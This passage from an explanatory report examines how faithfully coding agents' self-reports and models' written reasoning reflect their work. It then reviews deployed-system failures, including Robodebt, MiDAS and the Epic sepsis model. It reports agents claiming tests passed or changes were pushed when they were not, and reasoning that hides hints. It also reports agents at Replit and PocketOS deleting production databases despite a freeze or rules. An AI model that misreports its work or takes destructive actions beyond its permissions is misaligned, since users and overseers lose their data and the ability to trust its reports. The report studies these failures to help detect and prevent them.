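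Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|.

Here *P* is the plan, *L* is the log, and the vertical bars give the number of items. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order, with or without other steps in between. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the self-report refers to. If *m* actions match a claim, then

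omission = 1 − *m* / |*L*|.

Suppose a developer at the lender asks an agent to fix the payslip reader.

| Record | Content | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Stated plan | Read the code, edit it, run the tests | Read, write, execute |
| Execution log | Opens two files, edits one, opens a third, edits it | Read, read, write, read, write |
| Self-report | "I edited the payslip reader. All tests pass." | Write, execute |

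The longest series in both the plan and the log is "read, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The claim about editing matches one of the five logged actions and the claim about tests matches none, so omission is 1 − 1/5, or 0.8.

In the real sessions, average divergence was 0.36 and average omission was 0.906, which means the self-reports referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a language model each self-report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log. The average score was 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. They describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log.

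The scoring makes poor figures like these almost certain, and a summary is not meant to list every action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical self-report had four claims, each of which could match only one action. "I read all twelve configuration files" would match only one of the twelve reads. Omission therefore cannot fall below 0.93 in a typical session, however honest the agent is, and the median was 0.949. The reconstruction score has the same problem. A model that correctly lists four of 59 actions scores 0.13, and the median was 0.143.

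Both measures therefore mainly reflect how short the self-reports are. They still show that someone who reads only the self-report normally learns very little about the process. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a self-report that omits a lot is not a useful warning sign.

### Do self-reports drift towards the plan?

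In the payslip example, the self-report includes the tests that the agent planned but never ran. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for this pattern with a measure they call repair. If *R* is the self-report, then

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|.

Both claims in the example appear in the plan, in order, but only the edit appears in the log, so the repair score is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means that the self-report resembles the plan more than the logged work.

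The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so self-reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as execution departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The median was negative when agents followed their plans exactly and clearly positive when they departed furthest from them. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records made little difference.

Part of this rise follows from how repair is calculated, because repair can be positive only when the agent departs from the plan. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Anything the self-report shares with the plan it then also shares with the log, so repair cannot be above zero, whatever the agent writes afterwards.

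The way the researchers sorted actions into types could also create a false pattern. They classified plans and self-reports by wording, but log entries by tool or command. If "check the tests" counts as reading in the agent's text and as executing in the log, the agent will seem to have abandoned its plan and then described the plan as its work. Randomly swapping self-reports between sessions and recalculating the scores would show how much of the pattern comes from the method. The drift is plausible, but its size is unknown until someone does this.

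A departure from the plan is not itself a fault, because an agent may learn something from the first file it opens that makes the rest of the plan pointless. In these sessions, divergence from the plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code.

### "All tests pass"

Omission does not measure whether the claims are true. For that, someone has to compare each claim with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give these examples of claims that a person judged unsupported:

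| Claim | What the log contains |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Searches through the test files, but no test run |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits and a status check, but no push |
| "Created PR #117." | Commands that inspect an automated run, but none that creates a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) |

The examples show that agents make such claims, but it is much harder to establish how often. About half of the verdicts came from simple rules, such as searching the log for a file named in the claim, and most of the rest came from a language model. When the researchers compared 99 of the model's verdicts with hand coding, the two agreed in 56 per cent of cases, compared with about 45 per cent expected by chance. This gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

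The model's coding was also more favourable to the agent than the hand coding, with 67 per cent of the claims marked as supported, compared with 36 per cent. In 37 cases only the model marked the claim as supported, and in 7 only the person did.

Across all the sessions, the rules and the model together marked 35.3 per cent of claims as unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call this figure a lower bound because the model was lenient, but they sensibly draw no conclusion from it. Even if it is a lower bound on unsupported claims, it is not one on false claims, because the developer might, for example, have run the tests in another window and told the agent the result. The hand coding found 64 per cent of claims unsupported, but it covered only claims that the simple rules could not settle, so this is not a general rate either.

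*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using simulated tasks in which a program checks the final state of a database. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 customer-service tasks, and 36 per cent of those runs ended with a confident claim of success. In some of these runs, the agent may have done what it claimed but failed at another part of the task. The share with such a claim was 45 per cent for airline tasks, 47 per cent for retail tasks and only 3 per cent for telecoms tasks, in which the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks may help, though the telecoms tasks may have differed in other ways.

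Advani also had five language models judge whether agents had really succeeded. Even the best combination of model and instructions would rank a real success above a false one only 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A simple classifier trained on the words in the transcripts reached 83 per cent. The language models tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. The lenient judge in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study may have had the same weakness.

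### What developers notice and what they miss

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions in 1,639 projects. They used a language model to find episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept 16,118. In 22.6 per cent of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. Of all the episodes with a visible resolution, including those that did not involve misreporting, the agent corrected itself without prompting in only 3 per cent.

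The 22.6 per cent figure is a share of complaints, not of self-reports. False claims that developers believed are missing from the count, because the developers had no reason to object.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of episodes fell, so agents did not necessarily misreport more often. Part of the growth may also have come from a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting was more common. When Tang and colleagues analysed command-line and code-editor agents separately, the share still trended upwards in both groups, but neither trend was statistically significant.

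Yang and colleagues sampled 435 self-reports and compared their claims with the records of the work. They found at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence in 162 reports (37 per cent). One author labelled the claims and another verified the labels.

They also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a challenge. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, often after doing real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong copy of the project, so the developer's request was unfinished. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested an older version.

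Such errors are hard to spot from the self-report because most of it is true. But a model that has the records can find many of them. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models, and gave it a list of common faults to look for. It had a detection rate of 87 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. With only a one-line request, the same model had rates of 60 and 4 per cent. The detector did far better than Advani's judges, though the tasks and models differ. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

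The three studies of coding sessions confirm one another less strongly than they may seem to, because they all draw at least partly on the same public collection, SWE-chat. The developers in that collection chose to publish their logs and mostly used Claude models.

### Reasoning written before an answer

A log records a system's actions but not a model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a step report could show that text to the user. The text helps explain the answer only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches the computation that produced the answer. The verifiers described earlier test only whether a written step is correct, so they could approve a series of correct steps that had little to do with the model's answer.

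Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to the prompt. Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan. The tester asks again and adds that a senior manager favours approval. The model now recommends approval, citing the applicant's steady job. If it never mentions the manager, its stated reasoning leaves out what changed its answer.

The score covers only cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. If it switches on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of those 40, the score is 10/40, or 25 per cent.

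Another test is to alter the model's written reasoning. The tester might change a ratio from 40 per cent to 28.9 per cent and have the model continue from there. If the model now approves the loan, its answer depended on that line. If it still refuses, the answer may not have depended on the line, or the model may have corrected the altered figure. The tester can also cut the reasoning short. If the answer stays the same without the last five steps, it probably didn't depend on them.

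In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the history of both tests. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted biasing cues, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that models followed the cues without mentioning them. The same year, Lanham and colleagues shortened, corrupted and paraphrased the reasoning of Claude models. The models' answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

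Models trained to reason at length are not always better at reporting what influenced their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested 12 reasoning models with public weights, using six kinds of hint and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than size did.

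A user who sees only the final answer may learn even less about the hint than these scores suggest. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so brevity may explain some of the gap. Developers have also found that training can weaken this kind of monitoring by rewarding models for using hints that they seldom mention.

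The scores depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might follow the manager's suggestion by looking for arguments in favour of approval and then rely on those arguments. Its written reasoning would be incomplete but would still have contributed to the answer.

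The omission matters in a step report even if the written steps are accurate. A clerk who reads about the steady job can confirm it, but won't discover that the manager's opinion decided the case.

### When a concept score means more than its name

Concept bottleneck models can also have this problem. They compute the result only from named concepts that a user can read and correct, but a concept's score can carry information that its name does not describe, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone is male and stores the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

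Scores between 0 and 1 can easily carry such messages. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts. Suppose the concepts are "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". An image of a 7 should score close to zero on both, so the second part of the model would have to guess. But if the first part scores other odd digits 0.02 on "this is a 3" and even digits 0.01, the second part can learn to use the difference, even though a user would take both scores to mean "not a 3".

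Leakage can make a correct intervention harmful. In the earlier knee X-ray example, the grade was 0.5 plus the spur score plus 0.8 times the narrowing score. Suppose the model has also learned to raise the spur score by 0.3 when the bone looks unusually dense, a sign that has no concept of its own. One patient has dense bone, a narrowing score of 0.9 and no spurs. The spur score is 0.3 and the grade is 1.52, close to the true grade of 1.5. A radiologist sees that there are no spurs and changes the 0.3 to 0. The grade falls to 1.22, further from the true grade, because the correction also erased the information about bone density.

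Testing only the final results won't reveal leakage, because leakage often improves them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible using the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow at most 80 per cent accuracy and the model reaches 87, the leakage is 7 points. But a score of zero does not rule out leakage. If a model predicts its concepts badly, leaked information could raise its accuracy from 70 to 78 per cent, which is still below the 80 per cent limit.

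Developers can reduce leakage by rounding each concept to yes or no, which would remove the difference between 0.02 and 0.01. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that a weaker form of leakage remains. For example, a model could still encode extra information by outputting yes for "this is a 3" on some images of a 7.

Some models that allow leakage still respond to corrections at least as well as standard models do, according to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). This works if corrections do not overwrite the leaked information and training keeps the information about each concept separate. In the knee example, the model would need to store bone density separately from the spur score, so that the radiologist could correct the score without losing the bone density information. Developers should therefore test whether correcting a concept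 improves the result before letting users correct it.

### Linking each claim to the log

A practical remedy for agents is to attach evidence to each claim in the self-report. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a system that records an agent's session and turns it into a graph. Links in the graph show which action produced a file, which test checked it and which evidence supports a claim. A reviewer can trace a sentence in the self-report back to the original record.

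In one demonstration, an agent added a function to a software library and ran its tests. It then looked up how similar functions handled missing data, added a safeguard and ran another test. In its final message, the agent mentioned only one passing run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. Kim and colleagues present two such demonstrations and no test with users. A language model draws the graph's links, which can be wrong, so the system keeps the original records available.

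*TRACER* (2026) attaches evidence to each sentence of an answer. The agent has to state which tool result it used, which passage is relevant, and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that passage. A user could check a quotation almost instantly and spend more time on the inferences.

A link from a claim to an action shows that the agent had the evidence, but not that the evidence affected the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes using evidence from depending on it. Researchers establish dependence by replaying a run or removing the evidence. If the payslip reader opens a scan and records 3,600, a developer could rerun it with the salary box covered. If it still records 3,600, the figure did not come from the box.

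Claims about outcomes need a different link. "I edited the file" needs only the edit, but "all tests pass" needs the test run that established it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any outcome claim for which the log contains no such action. For the agent that worked on the payslip reader, the links might look like this:

| Claim | Entry the log should contain | What could still be wrong |
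|---|---|---|
| "I edited the payslip reader." | A change to the right file | The edit may not fix the fault |
| "All tests pass." | A complete test run after the last edit, with its result | The tests may not cover the fault |
| "The reader now gets this payslip right." | A run of the new version on the original scan, giving 2,600 | The reader may now misread other payslips |

The order of entries matters because agents sometimes change their work after testing it. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 faulty programs that agents had submitted as finished. In 15 cases, the agent had edited the program after its last test. A link to that test would be real but out of date. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that deals with this by storing a fingerprint of each file's contents with every logged action. It labels files as current, stale or unverified,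 and the agent cannot write the log itself.

Some of these checks are simple enough for an ordinary program to run. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) tested 10 claims by agents that they had fixed some code, checking whether the named piece of code existed and was in use where it should be. Four of the claims failed. Ten claims are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the check is easy to run and does not depend on how confident the agent sounds.

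Even a current link to a passing test can be weak evidence if the agent wrote the test. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages, 73.8 per cent of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7 per cent of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4 per cent for all stages. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* found one likely reason. In 71 of the 249 faulty programs, the agent's reference calculations shared an error or untested assumption with the program. If an agent mistakes another box on a payslip for the salary, it could build that mistake into both the payslip reader and the test, and the test would pass. The developer can avoid this by linking the claim to a test that uses payslips whose incomes a person has already recorded.

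## What happened in deployed systems whose steps were not checked?

A faulty step can do a lot of damage once a system handles thousands of real cases. In some of the best-documented failures, welfare systems in Australia and Michigan wrongly accused people of owing money or committing fraud, a hospital model missed most cases of sepsis, and coding agents deleted their users' databases.

### Robodebt

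Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, describes the process:

1. The welfare agency obtained a person's yearly earnings from the tax office.
2. Software compared them with the earnings the person had declared while on benefits.
3. If the two didn't match, a letter told the person to go online and explain.
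4. If the person didn't respond, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the tax office's figure, the software usually spread that figure evenly over the fortnights under review.
5. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid, the software recorded a debt. The agency could add a 10 per cent penalty and send debt collectors.

The fourth step failed because the law based each benefit payment on what the person actually earned that fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 in a fortnight.

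| | What happened | What averaging implied |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings for the year | 20,800 | 20,800 |
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | 0 | 800 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | 500 | 175 |
| Overpayment in 13 fortnights | 0 | 4,225 |

With the penalty, the student would owe 4,647.50 despite having done everything right. The division is correct, so the averaged figure fails the check only if the step objective is "income in this fortnight", as the law required.

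A compliance officer with the student's payslips could have seen the mistake immediately. Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to give details. Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments with as little staff involvement as possible. In-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and a policy adviser had warned that the debts might be wrong.

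The main way to correct errors was through a website. The agency left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the agency could have predicted that the software would average most people's incomes.

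Some people logged in and confirmed the yearly figure, an intermediate output, because it was right. Nobody had warned them that the software's next step would average it. By late January 2017, the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

The fault became public soon after September 2016, when the agency went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. By January 2017, the media were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. An investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled that investigation. It also found that another official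 had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while the two departments were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The Commission referred neither official for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, victims received about $112 million in 2022, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement worth another $475 million. About 125,000 claimants have registered, according to SBS, so the new settlement averages about $3,800 each.

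### MiDAS

Michigan used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide unemployment fraud cases between October 2013 and August 2015. The software looked for conflicts between a person's claim and other records, such as wages reported by an employer, and the agency sent the person a questionnaire. The software then applied logic trees (chains of yes-or-no rules). According to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), it could find fraud because a person had not returned the questionnaire or had chosen certain multiple-choice answers. The agency then stopped benefits, imposed penalties and collected the money, sometimes from wages or tax refunds.

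MiDAS failed at the step where it inferred fraud from mismatched earnings figures or an unreturned form. Fraud requires intent, and someone may not return a form because they never saw it. A mismatch can also be innocent. Northern Express describes a claimant who had to report her part-time pay every week but was paid every two weeks, so she divided each payment in half. If she earned 200 in one week and 400 in the next, for example, she would have reported 300 for each. The total would be right, but neither week would match her employer's figures. MiDAS determined without human review that she had committed fraud, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name.

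The claimant could have explained this in a sentence, and the employer's payroll records would have confirmed it. She could respond only through the questionnaire or an appeal, and both worked badly. She did not learn the details of the accusation until the end of her case. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that, according to the state auditor, poor notice in 2014 prevented people from appealing in time. Only 8 per cent of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal.

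Lawyers for the claimants helped bring the failure to light. Steve Gray, who ran a project for unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that he had noticed a big rise in fraud cases around the time the agency introduced the system. The agency ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and later reviewed the cases that had not gone to appeal. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

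| Original decision | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93 per cent error rate often given in news reports comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, as The Guardian reported. Both figures are the share of fraud findings that were wrong, not false-alarm rates, and neither measures how many people owed nothing. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not meant to cheat. The agency was judging its own cases, and claimants' lawyers might well have judged some of them differently.

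*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the reversals after the agency had reviewed about half of the cases with staff involvement. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, which is almost the same mistake as Robodebt's. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages would repeat the error, however carefully they read the rest of the file. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent therefore can't be taken as the benefit of human review, especially as the agency may have referred different kinds of case to investigators.

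The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024, a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people. By then, some had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic sells electronic health record software to hospitals, along with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculates a score from data in the patient's record, a high score triggers an alert, and a clinician decides what to do.

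Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Habib (2021), in a commentary on their study, gives a detection rate of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent, which means the model flagged 17 per cent of stays without sepsis. With an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with the condition. The alerts were most likely to help the patients who had not received antibiotics in time, but only 183 of the 843 were in that group, or one in every 38 flagged stays.

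The researchers attributed part of the problem to the step that defined what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of them accepts that Epic's own analysis isn't wrong, but objects that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A model could predict those codes well and still be of little use on a ward. The researchers did not measure how much of the poor performance came from this definition.

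A nurse who responds to an alert can see that it is false, but nobody gets an alert about a patient the model missed. Finding those patients required comparing the model's scores with the records of everyone who developed sepsis, which a hospital could have done before relying on the model. Clinicians could ignore an alert, but they could not correct the model itself because it was proprietary.

Research, not complaints, revealed the failure. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data. Wong and colleagues' figures therefore describe an older version of the model, and they come from a single health system.

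### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent wrote code, ran commands and reported back to him. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the live production database, which held real data.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* adds that the false claim delayed the recovery and that the agent had reportedly produced fake data and test results. Researchers have since counted such unfaithful self-reports in thousands of coding sessions.

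Replit's software could have detected that a command was aimed at the production database. Lemkin's only way to prevent the deletion was a written instruction, which the agent could ignore. He made the failure public in a series of posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback and add a mode in which the agent could only plan.

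A similar case occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent ran into a problem with its credentials while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It found an access token that was intended for a limited purpose but gave broad powers over the company's cloud storage. With one command, it deleted a storage volume that contained the production database and its backups. The cloud provider, Railway, did not ask for confirmation.

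The failed step was identifying what the command would delete. In a message quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. An engineer could have looked up what the volume contained, but nobody knew the deletion was coming, and it took nine seconds. As at Replit, the instructions included a rule against destructive actions, but nothing enforced it. The failure was obvious within hours because some rental companies could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. The most recent usable backup was months old.

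### A missing check or a missing decision

| Case | Check that could have exposed the fault | Who had to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Compare averaged incomes with payslips for a sample of people | Senior officials and ministers |
| MiDAS | Compare a sample of fraud findings with weekly wages and the claimants' explanations | The agency's managers |
| Epic sepsis model | Compare scores with the records of patients who developed sepsis | Hospitals and Epic |
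| Replit and PocketOS | Look up what a command will delete before running it | The developers of the agent and the database service |

The two deletions are the clearest cases for checking an intermediate output. In each case, the proposed command existed before any data was deleted, so an ordinary program could have blocked it until a person approved it. A check afterwards would have helped PocketOS little, because the same command also deleted the backups.

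A reviewer with the weekly wages and the claimants' accounts could have discovered the problem with MiDAS in an afternoon. If 85 per cent of its findings were wrong, the chance that five findings picked at random were all right was 0.15⁵, less than one in 10,000. The agency was also losing the great majority of appeals. Each successful appeal corrected one person's case but left the rule in place for everyone else, so fixing the rule required someone with authority over it to notice the pattern.

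Robodebt most needed someone with the authority to stop it. Sampling would have exposed the averaging, but the department's lawyers had identified the problem before the scheme began. The proposal that went to cabinet didn't mention averaging. Lawyers, a tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator were in a position to question the scheme afterwards, and the Royal Commission describes them as checks that "did not or could not" prevent it from continuing. The Commission's 57 recommendations include a system for bringing important tribunal cases to senior officials' attention and a proper process for responding to feedback from frontline staff, both of which would get news of a known fault to someone who could stop it.

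The sepsis model falls in between. Nobody could be sure of its detection rate at a hospital until someone measured it there. After Wong and colleagues measured it, other hospitals still had to decide whether the result applied to them and whether to keep using the alerts.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports often disagree about basic facts. *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a partly AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered his data. For PocketOS, Business Today writes that the agent misinterpreted a command to clean up unused resources, but it also quotes a message in which the agent wrote that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Much of the coverage relies on posts by the company's founder, and the agent's confession is a self-report, not an execution log.

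The larger problem is that successful checks are less likely to be reported than failures. If a clerk finds a faulty rule during a pilot and a manager removes it, there is no inquiry, no lawsuit and usually no news story. Case reports therefore can't show how often step checks succeed or how much they help.

Suppose 1,000 systems develop a serious fault, and half of them have step checks that catch 90 per cent of such faults early. The 500 unchecked systems and 50 of the checked ones cause a scandal, so 91 per cent of the scandals involve unchecked systems. But that share would be the same if the checks were useless and 91 per cent of all systems lacked them. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would also need to know how many systems had checks and caused no scandal.

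The known cases are also mostly errors that hurt someone who could complain. Averaging can hide real overpayments as well as create false ones. Under the simplified benefit rule, if someone on benefits all year earned 1,300 in each of three fortnights and declared nothing, they would have been overpaid by 1,500. Averaged over 26 fortnights, those earnings come to 150 per fortnight, which is within the limit, so the software would find no debt and the mistake would probably never appear in any inquiry.

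## What must be in place for step checks to detect failures after deployment?

A developer can test a pipeline before release on cases with known answers, but after release the answers may come late or not at all. A lender learns that it should have refused a loan only when the borrower misses payments, and it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, where the only feedback came from later financial losses or delays for patients. Coding agents are a rare exception, because a compiler and tests can check the code within minutes.

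The inputs also change, as employers switch payroll companies or applicants start sending phone photos instead of scans. Different teams update different components, sometimes without telling one another. Errors are usually rare by this stage, so a reviewer may see a hundred correct outputs for every wrong one.

Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* that a system may stay online and return technically valid responses while its predictions deteriorate. Monitoring a pipeline only for crashes and response times would miss this.

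### Enough people to answer the alarms

The check described earlier, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, flagged 585 of 10,000 payslips, of which 90 were misread. If 10,000 payslips arrive every day, reviewing the flagged ones at two minutes each takes 19.5 hours a day, which is work for nearly three people. A lender with one clerk, who opens 200 of the flagged payslips at random, will find about 31 of the 100 misreadings, even though the check flags 90 of them.

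A second check can help. Suppose it has the same two rates and its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| Rule for sending a payslip to the clerk | Flagged per day | Misread payslips among them | Share of flags that are right | Misreadings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags it | 585 | 90 | 15% | 10 |
| Both checks flag it | 106 | 81 | 77% | 19 |
| Either check flags it | 1,064 | 99 | 9% | 1 |

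In theory, requiring both flags misses nine more errors. But one clerk can open all 106 payslips and find 81 misreadings, compared with 31 before. A lender with plenty of staff might prefer to act on either flag if errors are very expensive.

These gains depend on the checks being independent, and Singh and Pawar's three gates were not. If faint print sets off both checks, the second might also flag half of the first one's false alarms. Under the stricter rule, the clerk would then get about 329 payslips, and only a quarter of them would contain a misreading.

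False alarms also build up along a pipeline. If each of ten steps has a check with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and the alarms are independent, 40 per cent of flawless runs will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To keep that share at 5 per cent, each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5 per cent. An organisation that checks every step therefore needs checks with much lower false-alarm rates than one that checks a single step, or it has to log most alarms without interrupting anyone.

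### Random audits of what the checks passed

Alarms reveal nothing about the outputs that pass, so someone has to audit a random sample of them. Even a sample with no errors is informative. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, the chance that *n* random outputs are all right is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If a lender checks 300 random payslips and finds no misreadings, the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, because a rate of 1 per cent or more would produce such a clean sample at most 4.9 per cent of the time. When a sample of *n* outputs contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three. A single misreading among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

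The rule assumes that the auditor spots every error in the sample. In the third Magentic-UI study, people recognised only about half of the wrong answers. If an auditor misses half the errors, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at 2 per cent instead of 1.

Auditing the output of a good check requires a large sample, which can take time to collect. In the example with one check, 9,415 payslips pass each day and ten of them are misread, about 0.1 per cent. A sample of 300 has only a 27 per cent chance of including a misread payslip. A sample of 3,000 with no misread payslips would put the upper limit on the misread rate at 0.1 per cent, and the lender could collect it over a month by auditing 100 payslips a day. But if the payslip reader got worse in the last week, the earlier results in the month's total would partly hide the change.

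Suspicious cases contain more errors, so sampling them is good for finding mistakes but can't give the error rate. Among the flagged payslips, 15 per cent are misread, which is 15 times the true rate. If a sample of suspicious cases contains no errors, that shows only that those suspicions were unfounded. A misreading that looks ordinary, such as 3,600, might never enter the sample, and complaints leave out most wrongful approvals.

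An organisation can combine the two approaches. Pan and colleagues report that teams using a language model as a judge had it score its confidence in each output. The teams sent low-confidence outputs to experts and also randomly sampled the high-confidence ones. To estimate the overall error rate, the lender weights each group's error rate by its share of payslips. Here, 5.85 per cent of payslips are flagged, and 15.4 per cent of those are wrong. The other 94.15 per cent have an error rate of about 0.1 per cent, so the overall rate is about 1 per cent.

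Auditing 300 whole applications is better than auditing 300 payslips from some applications and 300 ratios from others. The amount of checking is similar, but only an auditor who sees the whole application could notice that the pipeline had divided a month of debt payments by two weeks of pay.

### Comparing this month's inputs with last year's

Drift is a change over time in the data that a system receives, or in what those data mean. To look for it, developers compare recent data with data from a reference period when the system worked well. Lenders often use the population stability index. They divide a quantity such as income into bands and calculate

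PSI = Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ln(*a*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ),

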